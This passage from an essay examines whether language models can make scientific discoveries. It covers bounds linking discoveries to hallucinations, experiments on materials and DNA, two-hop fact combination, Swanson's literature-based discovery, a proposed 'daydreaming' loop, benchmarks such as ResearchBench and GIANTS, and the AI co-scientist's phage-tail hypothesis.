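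### Discoveries and errors from the same source

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore replace the assumption. They divide all possible statements into three groups.

- **Observed** statements are in the training data.
- **Frontier** statements are not in the training data, but the data makes them plausible without settling whether they are true. Given the data, each has a probability of being true that is at least α and at most β, where both numbers lie between 0 and 1.
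- **Arbitrary** statements are all the rest. Almost all of them are false, and nothing in the data distinguishes the few true ones.

They define a discovery as a true statement that was not in the training data. Practically all discoveries come from the frontier. They suggest that scientists often get there by abduction, which means guessing a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact.

Now let γ be the probability that a frontier statement from the model is true, averaged over the frontier statements that it produces. For every false frontier statement, the expected number of discoveries is

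γ ÷ (1 − γ), which lies between α ÷ (1 − α) and β ÷ (1 − β).

Uzunoglu and colleagues call this the exchange rate between discoveries and hallucinations. The proof is short, because if a share γ of the frontier statements is true, the rest must be false. If γ is one half, the model makes one discovery per falsehood. A model can get a better rate by sticking to near-certainties, but this produces incremental science, and bolder conjectures will be wrong more often.

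The exchange rate applies to any learner that has to judge from its training data alone, not just to language models. Uzunoglu and colleagues open with Isaac Newton, who found the laws of motion but also put great effort into alchemy and the search for hidden prophecies in the Bible. But Newton could check the laws of motion against the movements of the planets. This kind of check adds information that wasn't in the training data, so a system that discards whatever fails it can do much better than the exchange rate allows.

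The exchange rate compares discoveries with errors, but it doesn't reveal how often a model makes a discovery at all. For that, let P be the expected probability that the model's next statement is a discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove an upper bound,

P ≤ β · (MF + CE + √(3 ln(3/δ) ÷ n)),

and a lower bound,

P ≥ α · (1 − ρ) · (MF − CE − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) ÷ n)).

- MF is the share of once-seen facts, CE is the calibration error and n is the number of training documents, all as before.
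- α and β are the lowest and highest probabilities of truth on the frontier.
- ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that are arbitrary rather than on the frontier. A model with good scientific judgement has a small ρ.
- s measures how rare truth is. There are at most e^(−s) true statements for every arbitrary one.
- δ is the chance that a bound fails because the training sample was unusual, so each holds with probability 1 − δ.

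The proofs also assume that the model never gives a frontier statement the same probability as an observed one. Without this assumption, some of the probability that belongs to known facts could count towards frontier statements.

Suppose that 10% of the training facts appear once, the calibration error is 0.02, frontier statements have between a 5% and a 30% chance of being true, and half of the model's unseen statements are arbitrary. The terms with n, s and δ are negligible for a big enough sample. With a billion documents and δ = 0.05, for example, both square roots are below 0.0002. Then

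upper bound = 0.3 × (0.10 + 0.02) = 0.036,

lower bound = 0.05 × 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.002.

So between one in 500 and one in 28 of the model's statements is a discovery. On the frontier, the model makes between 2.3 and 19 false statements for each true one. Including its arbitrary statements, which are practically all false, raises this to between about 6 and 39.

Changing one number at a time shows what matters.

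| Change to the example | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| No unseen statements are arbitrary (ρ = 0) | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Half of the training facts appear once (MF = 0.5) | 0.012 | 0.156 |
| Calibration error rises to 0.10 | 0 | 0.060 |

The last row doesn't mean that a badly calibrated model makes no discoveries, only that the theorem no longer guarantees any.

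Facts that appear only once in the data help in the theorem because they are a sign that many more remain to be found. If nearly every fact appeared many times, few new ones of that kind would remain.

These bounds answer the joke well, since under reasonable assumptions some of what a pure imitator writes is both new and true. They also fit Sutton's more careful claim, because in the example about 85% or more of the new statements are false, and somebody or something has to find the true ones. The model itself may help, as Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations using only the model's internal activations, its probabilities or its answers to further questions.

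The numbers in the example are made up, though, and replacing them with real ones would be hard because, as Uzunoglu and colleagues admit, nobody has a good way to measure α and β. The theory also defines truth in a peculiar way. Das and Srivastava explain that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a statement counts as a fact if the source of the documents could have produced it. A fact that specialists have known for years is therefore a "discovery" if it was missing from the training data. In Boden's terms, the theorem is about psychological rather than historical novelty, and it doesn't address whether the statement is valuable.

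The theory also fits mathematics badly. The training data contains the usual axioms and definitions, so a perfect reasoner with unlimited time could work out every theorem that follows from them. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a statement obvious if the training data already determines that it is true, and obvious statements are not on the frontier. The most celebrated AI results of 2026 would then count as obvious, although mathematicians had failed for decades to find some of them. The theory measures how much the evidence leaves open but ignores the work of drawing conclusions from it, which is nearly all of the work in mathematics.

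### Tests on new materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested whether models trained on more items that appear only once make more discoveries. They used two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, with knowledge cutoffs of June and August 2024.

In the materials task, the model had to name the exact chemical formula of a material. The inputs were the elements it contains, roughly how stable it is, whether it conducts electricity, and the geometry of its crystal with the identities of the atoms removed. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 copy. An item counted as once-seen if its combination of elements appeared only once in the training set. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, have the same combination because both contain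 only hydrogen and oxygen.

The researchers built training sets in which the share of items seen only once ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They first trained each model on 10,000 examples whose answers gave only the formula, then on 4,000 more that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5. They had shown Claude the correct formula and told it to write as if it were deriving it.

With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test formulas when none of the training items were seen only once, 22.5% when half were, and 27.8% when all were. Without the crystal geometry, it found fewer formulas, but the share rose by almost the same amount, from 13.9% to 20.6%.

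In the genomics task, the model had to find the single edit to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would change the DNA's regulatory activity by specified amounts in three types of human cell. The first stage of training used 20,000 examples and the second 4,000. A sequence counted as once-seen if no other training example overlapped with it by more than 150 letters. Here too, discoveries rose with the share of once-seen sequences, for both models and after both stages of training, whether the model had one attempt or 16.

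Discoveries increased with the share of once-seen items even when the researchers held variety fixed, so greater variety alone does not explain the increase. They always drew 10,000 examples from 5,000 combinations of elements while raising the once-seen share from 0% to 40%. Letting the model reason for longer produced more discoveries but left the pattern unchanged.

When models were trained on the same data three or five times instead of once, the share of once-seen items no longer made much difference to discovery, but calibration error now rose with that share, as the theory would suggest. Extra passes helped only when there were few once-seen items, and did harm when there were many. This is probably because repetition pushes a model from learning general patterns towards memorising examples, so copying the data more closely can make it worse at going beyond that data.

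More surprisingly, the effect on hallucination depended on the test set. On held-out materials from the same 2024 database, more once-seen items led to both more discoveries and more false answers. On the 2025 materials, however, 98% to 99% of the answers were outside the training data, so the number of such answers could hardly grow. Instead, some answers that would have been false became correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two databases and note that their upper bound need not hold across such a shift. This is a problem for the theory, because real discovery usually involves a similar shift, but the result is encouraging for anyone hoping to get more discoveries without more errors.

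The experiments test the theorem less directly than they seem to. The theorem is about individual statements seen once in a natural sample of documents, whereas the experimenters chose the training sets and counted combinations of elements. The materials task also gives the model a lot of help, because somebody had already decided that a material with those elements and that geometry was worth describing. And a material may have been discovered before its formula first appeared in a database. The scoring was strict, though, since a different material with all the requested properties would have counted as a failure. The results probably show that models trained to imitate can fill in correct details they have never seen, about a quarter of the time with 16 tries, and that the choice of training data affects how often they do so.

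### Whether predicting one word at a time limits originality

The theorems so far treat a model as a list of probabilities and ignore how it learned them. As Kalai and Vempala point out, one can write any distribution over whole documents as a series of next-token probabilities, since

log p(document) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

The probability of any document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A next-token predictor can therefore, in principle, produce anything that any other text generator can. Kalai and Vempala add that this ignores how much computation it would take. A book is also a sequence of words, but few authors write one in a single pass from the first word to the last.

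*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that next-token training limits originality. It tests models on tasks simple enough for originality to be measured clearly, each of which requires an unstated plan before the first word. Some tasks require finding new connections in an abstract network of facts, a simplified version of making an analogy or a pun. Others require constructing new patterns, as someone does when designing a mathematics problem or a protein. In the experiments, next-token training led models to plan too little ahead and memorise too much.

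An invented example shows how short-sightedness could arise. Suppose a model has to write the names of two scientists and then the name of somebody who has worked with both. The natural approach is to choose the third person first. But during training the model always sees two correct names before it has to predict the third, so it can learn to identify who has worked with both without learning how to choose the pair. When it writes from scratch, it picks two plausible names, and there may be nobody who has worked with both.

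Two other kinds of training produced more diverse and original output. One, teacherless training, makes the model predict several tokens without seeing the correct ones in between. The other uses diffusion models, which start with noise and refine a whole passage at once. Nagarajan and colleagues also compared two ways of adding randomness. The usual way is to raise the "temperature", which makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step and so risks making the text incoherent. The alternative is to add random noise to the input, so that the model can follow one unusual plan consistently. This worked about as well, and sometimes better.

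This is some of the best evidence that the training method itself limits originality. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad et al., 2025), a survey of methods for getting research ideas out of LLMs, cites it when suggesting that next-token training or the architecture may impose structural limits. The survey also describes how hard it is to get ideas that are both new and sound by other means. Training that rewards originality tends to work in storytelling but carries over poorly to science. Giving a model relevant papers makes its ideas sounder but can keep them close to the papers' content.

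Calling what Nagarajan and colleagues found a "structural limit" seems too strong. The tasks are small and artificial, and a model that produces one token at a time can still plan by writing notes before it answers. The methods that did better are also ways of training language models, so if they work at scale, the weakness can be fixed by changing how the models are trained.

### Impossible, or only improbable

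A standard language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero at every step. The probability of a text is the product of these token probabilities, so every finite text, including a correct proof of any theorem, also has a probability above zero. Many products cut off the least likely tokens when they generate text, but users of open-weight models can change this setting. Kalai and Vempala note that a model that gives every text a nonzero probability will occasionally hallucinate. They treat this as trivial and consider how often it happens the only interesting question.

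An LLM can produce a new truth by chance, as random typing can, so what matters is how likely it is to do so. Small improvements in the model can raise that likelihood enormously. If a model gives each correct token of a particular 5,000-token proof a probability of 0.99 on average (using the geometric mean), its chance of writing the whole proof is 0.99^5000, or about one in 7 × 10^21. At 0.999 per token, the chance is about one in 150. An improvement that would be barely noticeable in any one sentence therefore makes a practically impossible proof fairly easy to produce. There are usually many acceptable proofs, so the true chances are higher, but the pattern is the same.

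So anybody who wants to prove that language models can't make discoveries has to show that the rate stays negligible whatever developers do. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, make the most explicit recent attempt. They argue that a task lies beyond an LLM's "novelty horizon" if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it requires extrapolation outside the convex hull of the training data
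- it requires causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations don't encode
- it requires information from after the training data ends.

The convex hull of some points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. When data has many dimensions, almost everything lies outside the hull. A point inside it must, on every coordinate, fall between the lowest and highest values already seen. With 1,000 random examples and 10,000 independent coordinates, the chance that a new example from the same source does so is about two in a billion. Real data is less random than this, but lying outside the hull is still a poor guide to what a model will fail at, because ordinary new examples can lie outside it too.

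The condition about causal reasoning has a different problem. A language model's behavior depends on the probabilities it has learned, so saying it can't do reasoning that those probabilities don't encode is true but uninformative. A person can't do reasoning that their brain doesn't support either. Predicting what a model can't do would require knowing which kinds of causal reasoning it has failed to learn.

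Kimuya and colleagues tested their idea with an electrical experiment, a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They compared real measurements with data from two scripts written by an LLM, one given only the basic circuit values and the other given the full experimental procedure. Both scripts produced unrealistic data. The real measurements departed from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms, as one would expect from separate, noisy instruments. In the LLM's data the discrepancy was about 5 × 10^−17 ohms, probably a rounding error from calculating one quantity from the others. The script based on the full procedure kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, so it missed the range in which the diodes matter. It also produced far too many extreme values.

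Kimuya and colleagues conclude that the architecture causes the limit, since more detailed instructions didn't help. But they varied only the prompt. To show that the architecture is responsible, they would also have to show that the failure persists with better training and access to tools. The task is also a strange test of discovery, because it asks a model to make up measurements that will pass for real ones. Measurements invented by a physicist who hadn't tested the circuit would probably also fail a forensic examination.

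The three conditions rest on the premise that LLMs have no model of physical reality, only statistics about text. But such a model can be partial. In the materials experiment, gpt-oss-20b found 27.8% of the formulas when given all the information. Its success rate fell as the researchers removed the crystal geometry, energy, electronic character and other properties, reaching 13.9% with only the list of elements. The model was evidently using some relationship between a material's properties and its composition, which is part of understanding chemistry, though far from all of it. People have an advantage because they grow up handling physical objects, but that advantage is smaller for quarks or distant galaxies, which physicists also know only through instruments and calculations.

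Other arguments for a ceiling rest on the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. A short window could make a particular model worse at research, but it's hard to see how it could make discovery impossible. People can hold only a few items in mind at a time, and they manage long projects by writing things down. An agent system can also keep notes and look things up, and by 2025 some models could take in about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words.

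The halting problem is an even weaker reason. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This limits all software equally, including AlphaGo and AlphaProof, and any mathematician who follows a fixed method. The claim that human minds can do something no computer can would need a separate argument. Turing's theorem also rules out only a method that works in every case, and a discovery requires an answer to just one question.

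The condition about later information is the most convincing of the three. If nobody has measured how a certain circuit behaves, and known theory doesn't determine the answer, reading won't reveal it. A language model's guess may be right, but somebody has to run the experiment to find out. The same is true of human readers, and the remedy for both is access to a laboratory.

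## Connecting facts from separate fields

Some discoveries can start from evidence that is already in print but that nobody has put together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge". In 1986 he suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers tighten until the fingers turn white and numb. Swanson was not a doctor and had run no experiments, but had found the idea by searching the medical literature.

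*EpiphaNet*, a 2010 paper on a search tool inspired by Swanson, describes how he connected fish oil to Raynaud's. A search for Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Swanson then searched for articles about those blood factors whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and learned that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. In general terms, one group of articles links A (fish oil) to B (blood thickness), another links B to C (Raynaud's), and nobody has linked A to C. Swanson called such literatures "complementary but disjoint", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*.

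The links don't prove that A treats C. Thick blood might be an effect of Raynaud's rather than a cause, in which case thinning it wouldn't treat the disease. So the method produces a hypothesis that somebody still has to test.

In 1988 Swanson found eleven indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium. A doctor named Vosgerau had already reported in 1973 that magnesium injections quickly stopped migraine attacks in ten patients (Swanson, 2011, *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*). Other researchers cited that article only twice in the next fifteen years. In the decade after Swanson drew attention to it and two other neglected papers, about 57 articles cited at least one of the three, and all but two also cited Swanson. Swanson guessed that nobody had cared about the treatment until someone could suggest how it might work.

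### What the clinical trials found

In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. Among those taking fish oil, the median time before cold set off an attack rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, benefited. Researchers could no longer trigger an attack in five of the 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

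Larger reviews have not confirmed that fish oil helps with Raynaud's. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) covered 20 trials of treatments for Raynaud's, three of which tested essential fatty acids, the kind of fat in fish oil. It found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement, though most of the trials were old and of poor quality.

Magnesium has done somewhat better in trials. *Dietary Modulation of Migraine*, a 2026 review, lists two trials from 1996 with conflicting results. In one, attacks became 42% less frequent with magnesium and 16% less frequent with a placebo. In the other, about 29% of patients in each group improved. *Magnesium and Migraine* cites a 2016 analysis of ten trials of oral magnesium, which found both fewer and milder attacks. *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 trials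 of various supplements and found that magnesium reduced the severity of attacks by 3.6 points on a ten-point scale. Attacks also fell by 0.8 a month, but that drop could have been due to chance.

If a discovery has to be correct to count, magnesium probably qualifies, but fish oil remains doubtful. These are the standard examples of discovery by connecting literatures, so it would be unfair to expect every connection an LLM proposes to be correct.

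### Half a trillion pairs

An LLM trained on the medical journals of 1985 would have contained all the facts Swanson used, but it might never have combined them. A prompt about Raynaud's makes words about cold fingers and blood vessels likely. It makes fish oil likely only if the training text already links fish oil to Raynaud's, in which case the connection isn't new. The model can connect the separate facts only if something makes both active at once.

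One could simply put every pair of concepts in front of the model, but the number of pairs is enormous. A million concepts form

1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 = 499,999,500,000 pairs,

or about half a trillion. At one pair a second, a single reader would need nearly 16,000 years. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens about each pair and a million tokens cost $1. Then the whole job costs $500 million, which is a lot but less than large AI companies spend on computing. Going through every group of three concepts would cost about $167 trillion.

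Sorting the results could be harder than producing them. If one pair in a million contains a good idea, 500 billion pairs contain 500,000 good ideas. A judge that wrongly approves 1% of the bad pairs will approve about five billion of them, or 10,000 for every good one.

Narrowing the search makes it much cheaper. Swanson counted 9,284 terms for diseases and 32,726 for substances in a standard medical index, which makes about 304 million pairs. At the same made-up price, a model could go through all of them for about $304,000. Starting from one disease or research question leaves just under a million of the half trillion pairs, which would cost about $1,000. Swanson's Raynaud's search had this advantage, since he already knew which disease he was interested in.

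The lack of a known link between two topics is weak evidence that there is one to discover. Swanson searched article titles for 846 randomly chosen pairs of a substance and a disease and found no articles for 789 of them. Most of those pairs are probably unrelated.

Counting shared connections works poorly too. In 2004, *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything in the literature by how many intermediate terms it shared with Raynaud's, and fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium came 166th for migraine. Ten years later, the method in *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* ranked magnesium first for migraine, using only records from before 1988 and a filter trained to recognise useful relationships. This is a big improvement, but researchers who already know the answer can keep adjusting a method until it finds that answer.

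### Joining two facts with and without writing

LLMs can fail to combine two facts even when a question makes clear which ones are needed. Researchers study this with "two-hop" questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The first hop leads to John Lennon and the second to Yoko Ono. Models often get such questions wrong when they have to answer immediately, even if they can give each fact separately, but they usually get them right when they can first write out the intermediate step, such as "the performer is John Lennon".

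In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts by fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. Two such facts were that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They also gave the models 450 worked examples of joining such facts, then asked questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and answered the combined questions well when they could write out their reasoning. When they couldn't, all four, including GPT-4o, did no better than chance.

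The same researchers found that small changes to the set-up removed this apparent structural limit. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, could combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step if both had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one from pretraining. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name Scala's creator. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly, though it could supply the second fact only about 65% of the time.

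LLMs sometimes fail to connect two facts even when both are in the prompt. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that LLMs tend to guess when the prompt also contains distracting statements. A tiny model they trained on the task guessed for a long time, then quite suddenly reached 100% accuracy.

These failures happen partly because a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all LLMs, passes each token through a stack of layers only once, from bottom to top. To join two facts without writing out the intermediate step, the model has to recall "Hay" in a lower layer so that a higher layer can look up where Hay was born. If the higher layers can't do that lookup, the model can't send "Hay" back to the lower ones. Writing "Hay" solves the problem because the word then enters at the bottom of the stack as a new token.

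In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts. It learned to combine two facts in new ways if the second fact had served as a second step during training, but it always failed if it had seen that fact only on its own. The lower layers correctly identified the person or thing linking the two facts, but the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers sent the result through the same layers a second time, a design called a looped transformer.

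Looping helps models combine facts, but less reliably when they are trained to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) points out that controlled studies usually train a model to predict only the answer, whereas real LLMs learn to predict every token. Two of the paper's three new looped models answered unseen two-hop questions almost perfectly when trained on answers alone. With training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model could still recall both facts.

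Ordinary pretraining at a larger scale produces some ability to connect facts, but slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on perhaps the simplest two-hop question, asking for a person's birth year when it depends on someone else's. Only models with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained on a trillion tokens, got about half of the answers right, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt. The leading models are much larger and may well do better.

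The most encouraging result comes from Shi (November 2026), whose *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* argues that fine-tuning stores a new fact in the wrong form. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model will say her country is Japan, but when asked who her country's head of state is, it may name her old country's. Shi found that the representation of the phrase "her country" in the model's middle layers still resembled that of her old country.

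Shi therefore added a term to the training objective:

‖h(her country) − e(Japan)‖² ÷ ‖e(Japan)‖²

Here h is the model's internal state, at a chosen layer, after it reads a description of her country, and e is the original model's state at the same layer after it reads the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Reducing the term brings the two states closer together. A second term keeps the countries the model associates with other people unchanged. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 30% of 213 two-hop questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% after Shi's method, which used no two-hop questions in training. It got only 54% right on the same kind of question about facts from its own pretraining. The method also worked on two other small models and on one with 14 billion parameters.

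LLMs are weak at joining facts without writing out their reasoning, partly because of how they are built. A change in training repairs much of this weakness in small models, and written reasoning mostly avoids it. But neither would have been enough to find the fish-oil idea, because two-hop questions specify what to join, and nobody had asked what fish oil might do for Raynaud's.

### A loop for daydreaming

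In the essay *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen answers Patel that LLMs don't make connections because nobody asks them to and they never think unprompted. When people's minds wander, they may suddenly remember a word, think of a retort hours too late or, very occasionally, have a brilliant idea. Branwen suggests that the brain constantly tries out combinations of memories in the background, and that only the interesting ones reach consciousness. He offers this as an illustration of a possible answer, not as established neuroscience.

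An LLM could do something similar in four steps:

1. **Sample.** A program picks two items at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. **Propose.** A model looks for a link that isn't obvious. The prompt asks, for example, whether the two items represent the same problem in different fields, whether they contradict each other and whether they could be combined to solve something.
3. **Filter.** A second prompt asks a model to act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
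4. **Store.** The program adds the good results to the store, where later rounds can pick them.

Because the last step stores good ideas, the loop isn't limited to a fixed list of pairs. Adding one new idea to a million old ones creates a million new pairs. Storing ideas also lets the loop combine three or more things without searching through every group of three. If two of them make a good idea, the loop can store it and combine it with the third later. The loop will miss combinations in which no two parts are interesting together, but Branwen thinks those may be too rare to matter.

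The loop relies on its critic. Branwen argues that recognising a good idea is easier than having one, as it's easier to laugh at a pun than to make one up. But he also worries that the search is "dangerously self-adversarial", since with enough ideas, some will eventually fool the critic. Those mistakes would then be stored and used to form later ideas. This could be a serious problem, given the five billion false approvals in the example above.

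Branwen thinks nobody offers such a system mainly because it would cost too much. Nearly all pairs are useless, and the far-fetched ones may be the most valuable, so there may be no cheap way to skip the bad ones. He guesses from the human example that daydreaming would make an LLM at most about 20 times as expensive to use, but he also says a good answer might cost a hundred times as much. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight on a subject they hadn't asked about. Companies might, because they could train cheaper models on the results, and competitors couldn't easily copy ideas they didn't know to ask about.

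These numbers are very rough. Nobody knows how much of the brain's effort goes into daydreaming, and a multiple of ordinary running costs isn't enough to estimate how many good ideas the money would buy. The mathematical results of 2026 don't show whether undirected daydreaming would work either, because they came from problems people had already stated.

If Branwen is right, the missing connections are an engineering problem. The loop needs a database, two prompts and a lot of computing power, but no change to the language model. He also suspects that models need to keep learning after training, which would be a bigger change but would not mean abandoning language models. The case for a structural limit would be stronger if someone ran the loop on a large scale with a competent critic and it still produced nothing valuable.

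Several systems already do parts of this. The best known, Google's AI co-scientist, proposes, criticises and ranks hypotheses, but it starts from a scientist's question. Researchers have also tested individual steps by hiding the central idea of a published paper and seeing whether a model can recover it.

### Finding the right ingredients

In *ResearchBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find the papers that had inspired a piece of research. They collected 1,386 papers published in 2024 across 12 disciplines and used an LLM to split each one into a research question, a summary of earlier work, two or three inspirations and a hypothesis. One of their examples is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The question was how a network with many layers could learn from data, and the inspiration was the chain rule from calculus. Experts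 checked how the LLM had split 62 of the papers and found major errors in 8% of them.

For each paper, the model received the question and 75 candidate papers. Besides the true inspirations, these included roughly 25 closely related papers, 25 from the same discipline and 25 from unrelated disciplines. The model picked three papers from each group of 15, then three from the 15 it had picked. GPT-4o's final three included a given true inspiration 45.7% of the time, compared with 4% for random choice.

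Among Llama models, the score rose from 12% with one billion parameters to 38% with eight billion, but only to 45% with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues call finding inspirations the bottleneck for automated discovery and suggest that it depends on intuition that models acquire in pretraining. The models they tested are now old, so this leveling off may not hold for newer ones.

The other two tasks covered later stages. In one, models were given the true inspirations and wrote hypotheses. The best model, Qwen Plus, earned 57% of the available marks for matching the real hypothesis. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the real hypothesis over a false one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

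Choosing three papers from 75 narrows the field by a factor of 25, which is much easier than choosing three from a library of ten million, where the factor is more than three million. The models also strongly preferred papers close to the question. GPT-4o's final three included about 10% of the closely related wrong papers but only 0.09% of those from unrelated disciplines. This preference makes sense when the unrelated papers are random, but it might also lead a model to reject a useful idea from another field, such as the chain rule. The overall score combines inspirations from nearby and distant fields, so a model could score well while being bad at making distant connections.

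### Predicting a paper from its parents

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) gives the model the ideas it needs to combine, so it doesn't have to search for them. An LLM read each of 17,839 papers from eight broad fields and named two earlier papers whose ideas that paper combined. The model being tested saw summaries of the two earlier papers and had to predict the insight that came from combining them. Another LLM, Gemini 3 Pro, scored how closely the prediction matched the real insight, from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or 4 means the same topic but a different idea, 5 or 6 means partial overlap with something central missing, and 7 or 8 means a strong match.

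The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, for the task. They first trained it to imitate the real insights, with and without reasoning written by Gemini 3 Pro that led up to them. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight predictions for each pair of parent papers and an LLM rewarded the ones closest to the real insight. They called the result GIANTS-4B. Its training papers were all about language processing and came out before July 2023, while the 7,504 test papers came from many fields and appeared later.

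| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, before special training | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating real insights | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating insights and reasoning | 5.05 |
| GIANTS-4B, after reinforcement learning | 5.97 |

The large models did no better than a small one, which suggests that general scaling doesn't improve this skill much. Reinforcement learning helped far more than imitation, and the improvement carried over to fields outside the training set, such as physics and biology. This is what one would expect if the gap is an engineering problem. Two doctoral students compared 30 pairs of predictions, and when they had a preference, they judged GIANTS-4B's prediction closer to the real insight than the untrained model's about 90% of the time. But GIANTS-4B's average score was just under 6, so it typically still missed something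 central.

Qwen3-4B came out in 2025, so its pretraining could have included some of the test papers, and the same is true of the Gemini models. Any such leakage can't have helped very much, though, or the untrained models would have scored higher.

An LLM chose the parent papers by reading the finished paper, so supplying them reveals in advance that these two papers are worth combining. If someone had handed Swanson one article on Raynaud's and one on fish oil and told him that they belonged together, he would have had little left to do. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge this by dividing discovery into two steps, choosing the parents and combining them, and testing only the second.

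Giving the model the parent papers makes the test too easy in one respect, yet the scores show that the parents don't fully determine the answer. Two papers on machine learning can combine in dozens of ways, and a model scores well only if it finds the one that somebody published. A better idea that nobody has had yet would get a low mark. The test therefore measures how well a model predicts what researchers do next rather than whether its ideas are good. Testing models with only one of the parents, or with a parent replaced by a similar paper, would show how much of the answer comes from the pairing.

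### The AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

The most famous claim that an AI system connected published facts as Swanson did is about bacteria. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on its Gemini 2.0 model. Some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs and refines the winners.

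José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London tried it on a problem whose solution they had found but not yet published. They study pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which sit in the chromosomes of bacteria and spread from one bacterium to another with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. The cf-PICIs make their own heads but no tails. The same cf-PICIs turned up in several species, which was puzzling because a phage tail usually fits only a narrow range of hosts.

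Years of experiments had shown the team that the heads leave the cell without tails and then pick up tails from phages of different species, so the same DNA can get into different kinds of bacteria. The researchers gave the co-scientist a short description of the background and asked how cf-PICIs spread so widely. Two days later it returned five hypotheses. The top-ranked one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of many different phages. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not. He also said that the other four hypotheses made sense, and that his group had begun work on one they had never considered.

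In March 2025, *New Scientist* reported the objection that much of the answer was already in print. In 2023, members of the same group had published a paper whose title stated that cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread in nature, and the co-scientist had that paper. Given that cf-PICIs take tails from phages and that tails determine the host, it's a short step to suggest that these elements take tails from several kinds of phage.

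Penadés replied that everything had indeed been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. His reply is partly convincing. The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper knew these facts better than anyone, but they missed the answer for some time because they assumed that a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. The co-scientist may have avoided this assumption through insight, or it may simply have failed to notice the limitation, and we can't tell which from its answer alone.

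The objection shows that the co-scientist connected closely related papers in one small field, and that people had done most of the searching by choosing the question and supplying the background. It doesn't show that the co-scientist did nothing, since Swanson's ideas also came entirely from published work. In Boden's terms, the idea was new to the system but not to the world, because the team had already found it.

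## Trying, checking and remembering

Penadés could tell that the co-scientist's top hypothesis was right because his team had already done the experiments. Usually nobody knows the answer in advance, so a good idea among many bad ones is useful only if there is a way to identify it. A checker can do this, which provides the evaluation that Sutton finds missing from pure imitation and lets a model make a discovery even if nearly all its attempts are wrong.

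### What a thousand attempts buy

Suppose a model has a correct idea with probability 0.002 on each attempt, which was the lower bound in the worked example on discovery rates. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^N.

The chance of getting at least one correct idea is about 18% with 100 attempts, 86% with 1,000 and 99% with 2,300. On average, 1,000 attempts produce two correct ideas. Without a checker, someone who picks one of the 1,000 at random has a 0.2% chance of choosing a correct idea, the same as if they had made only one attempt.

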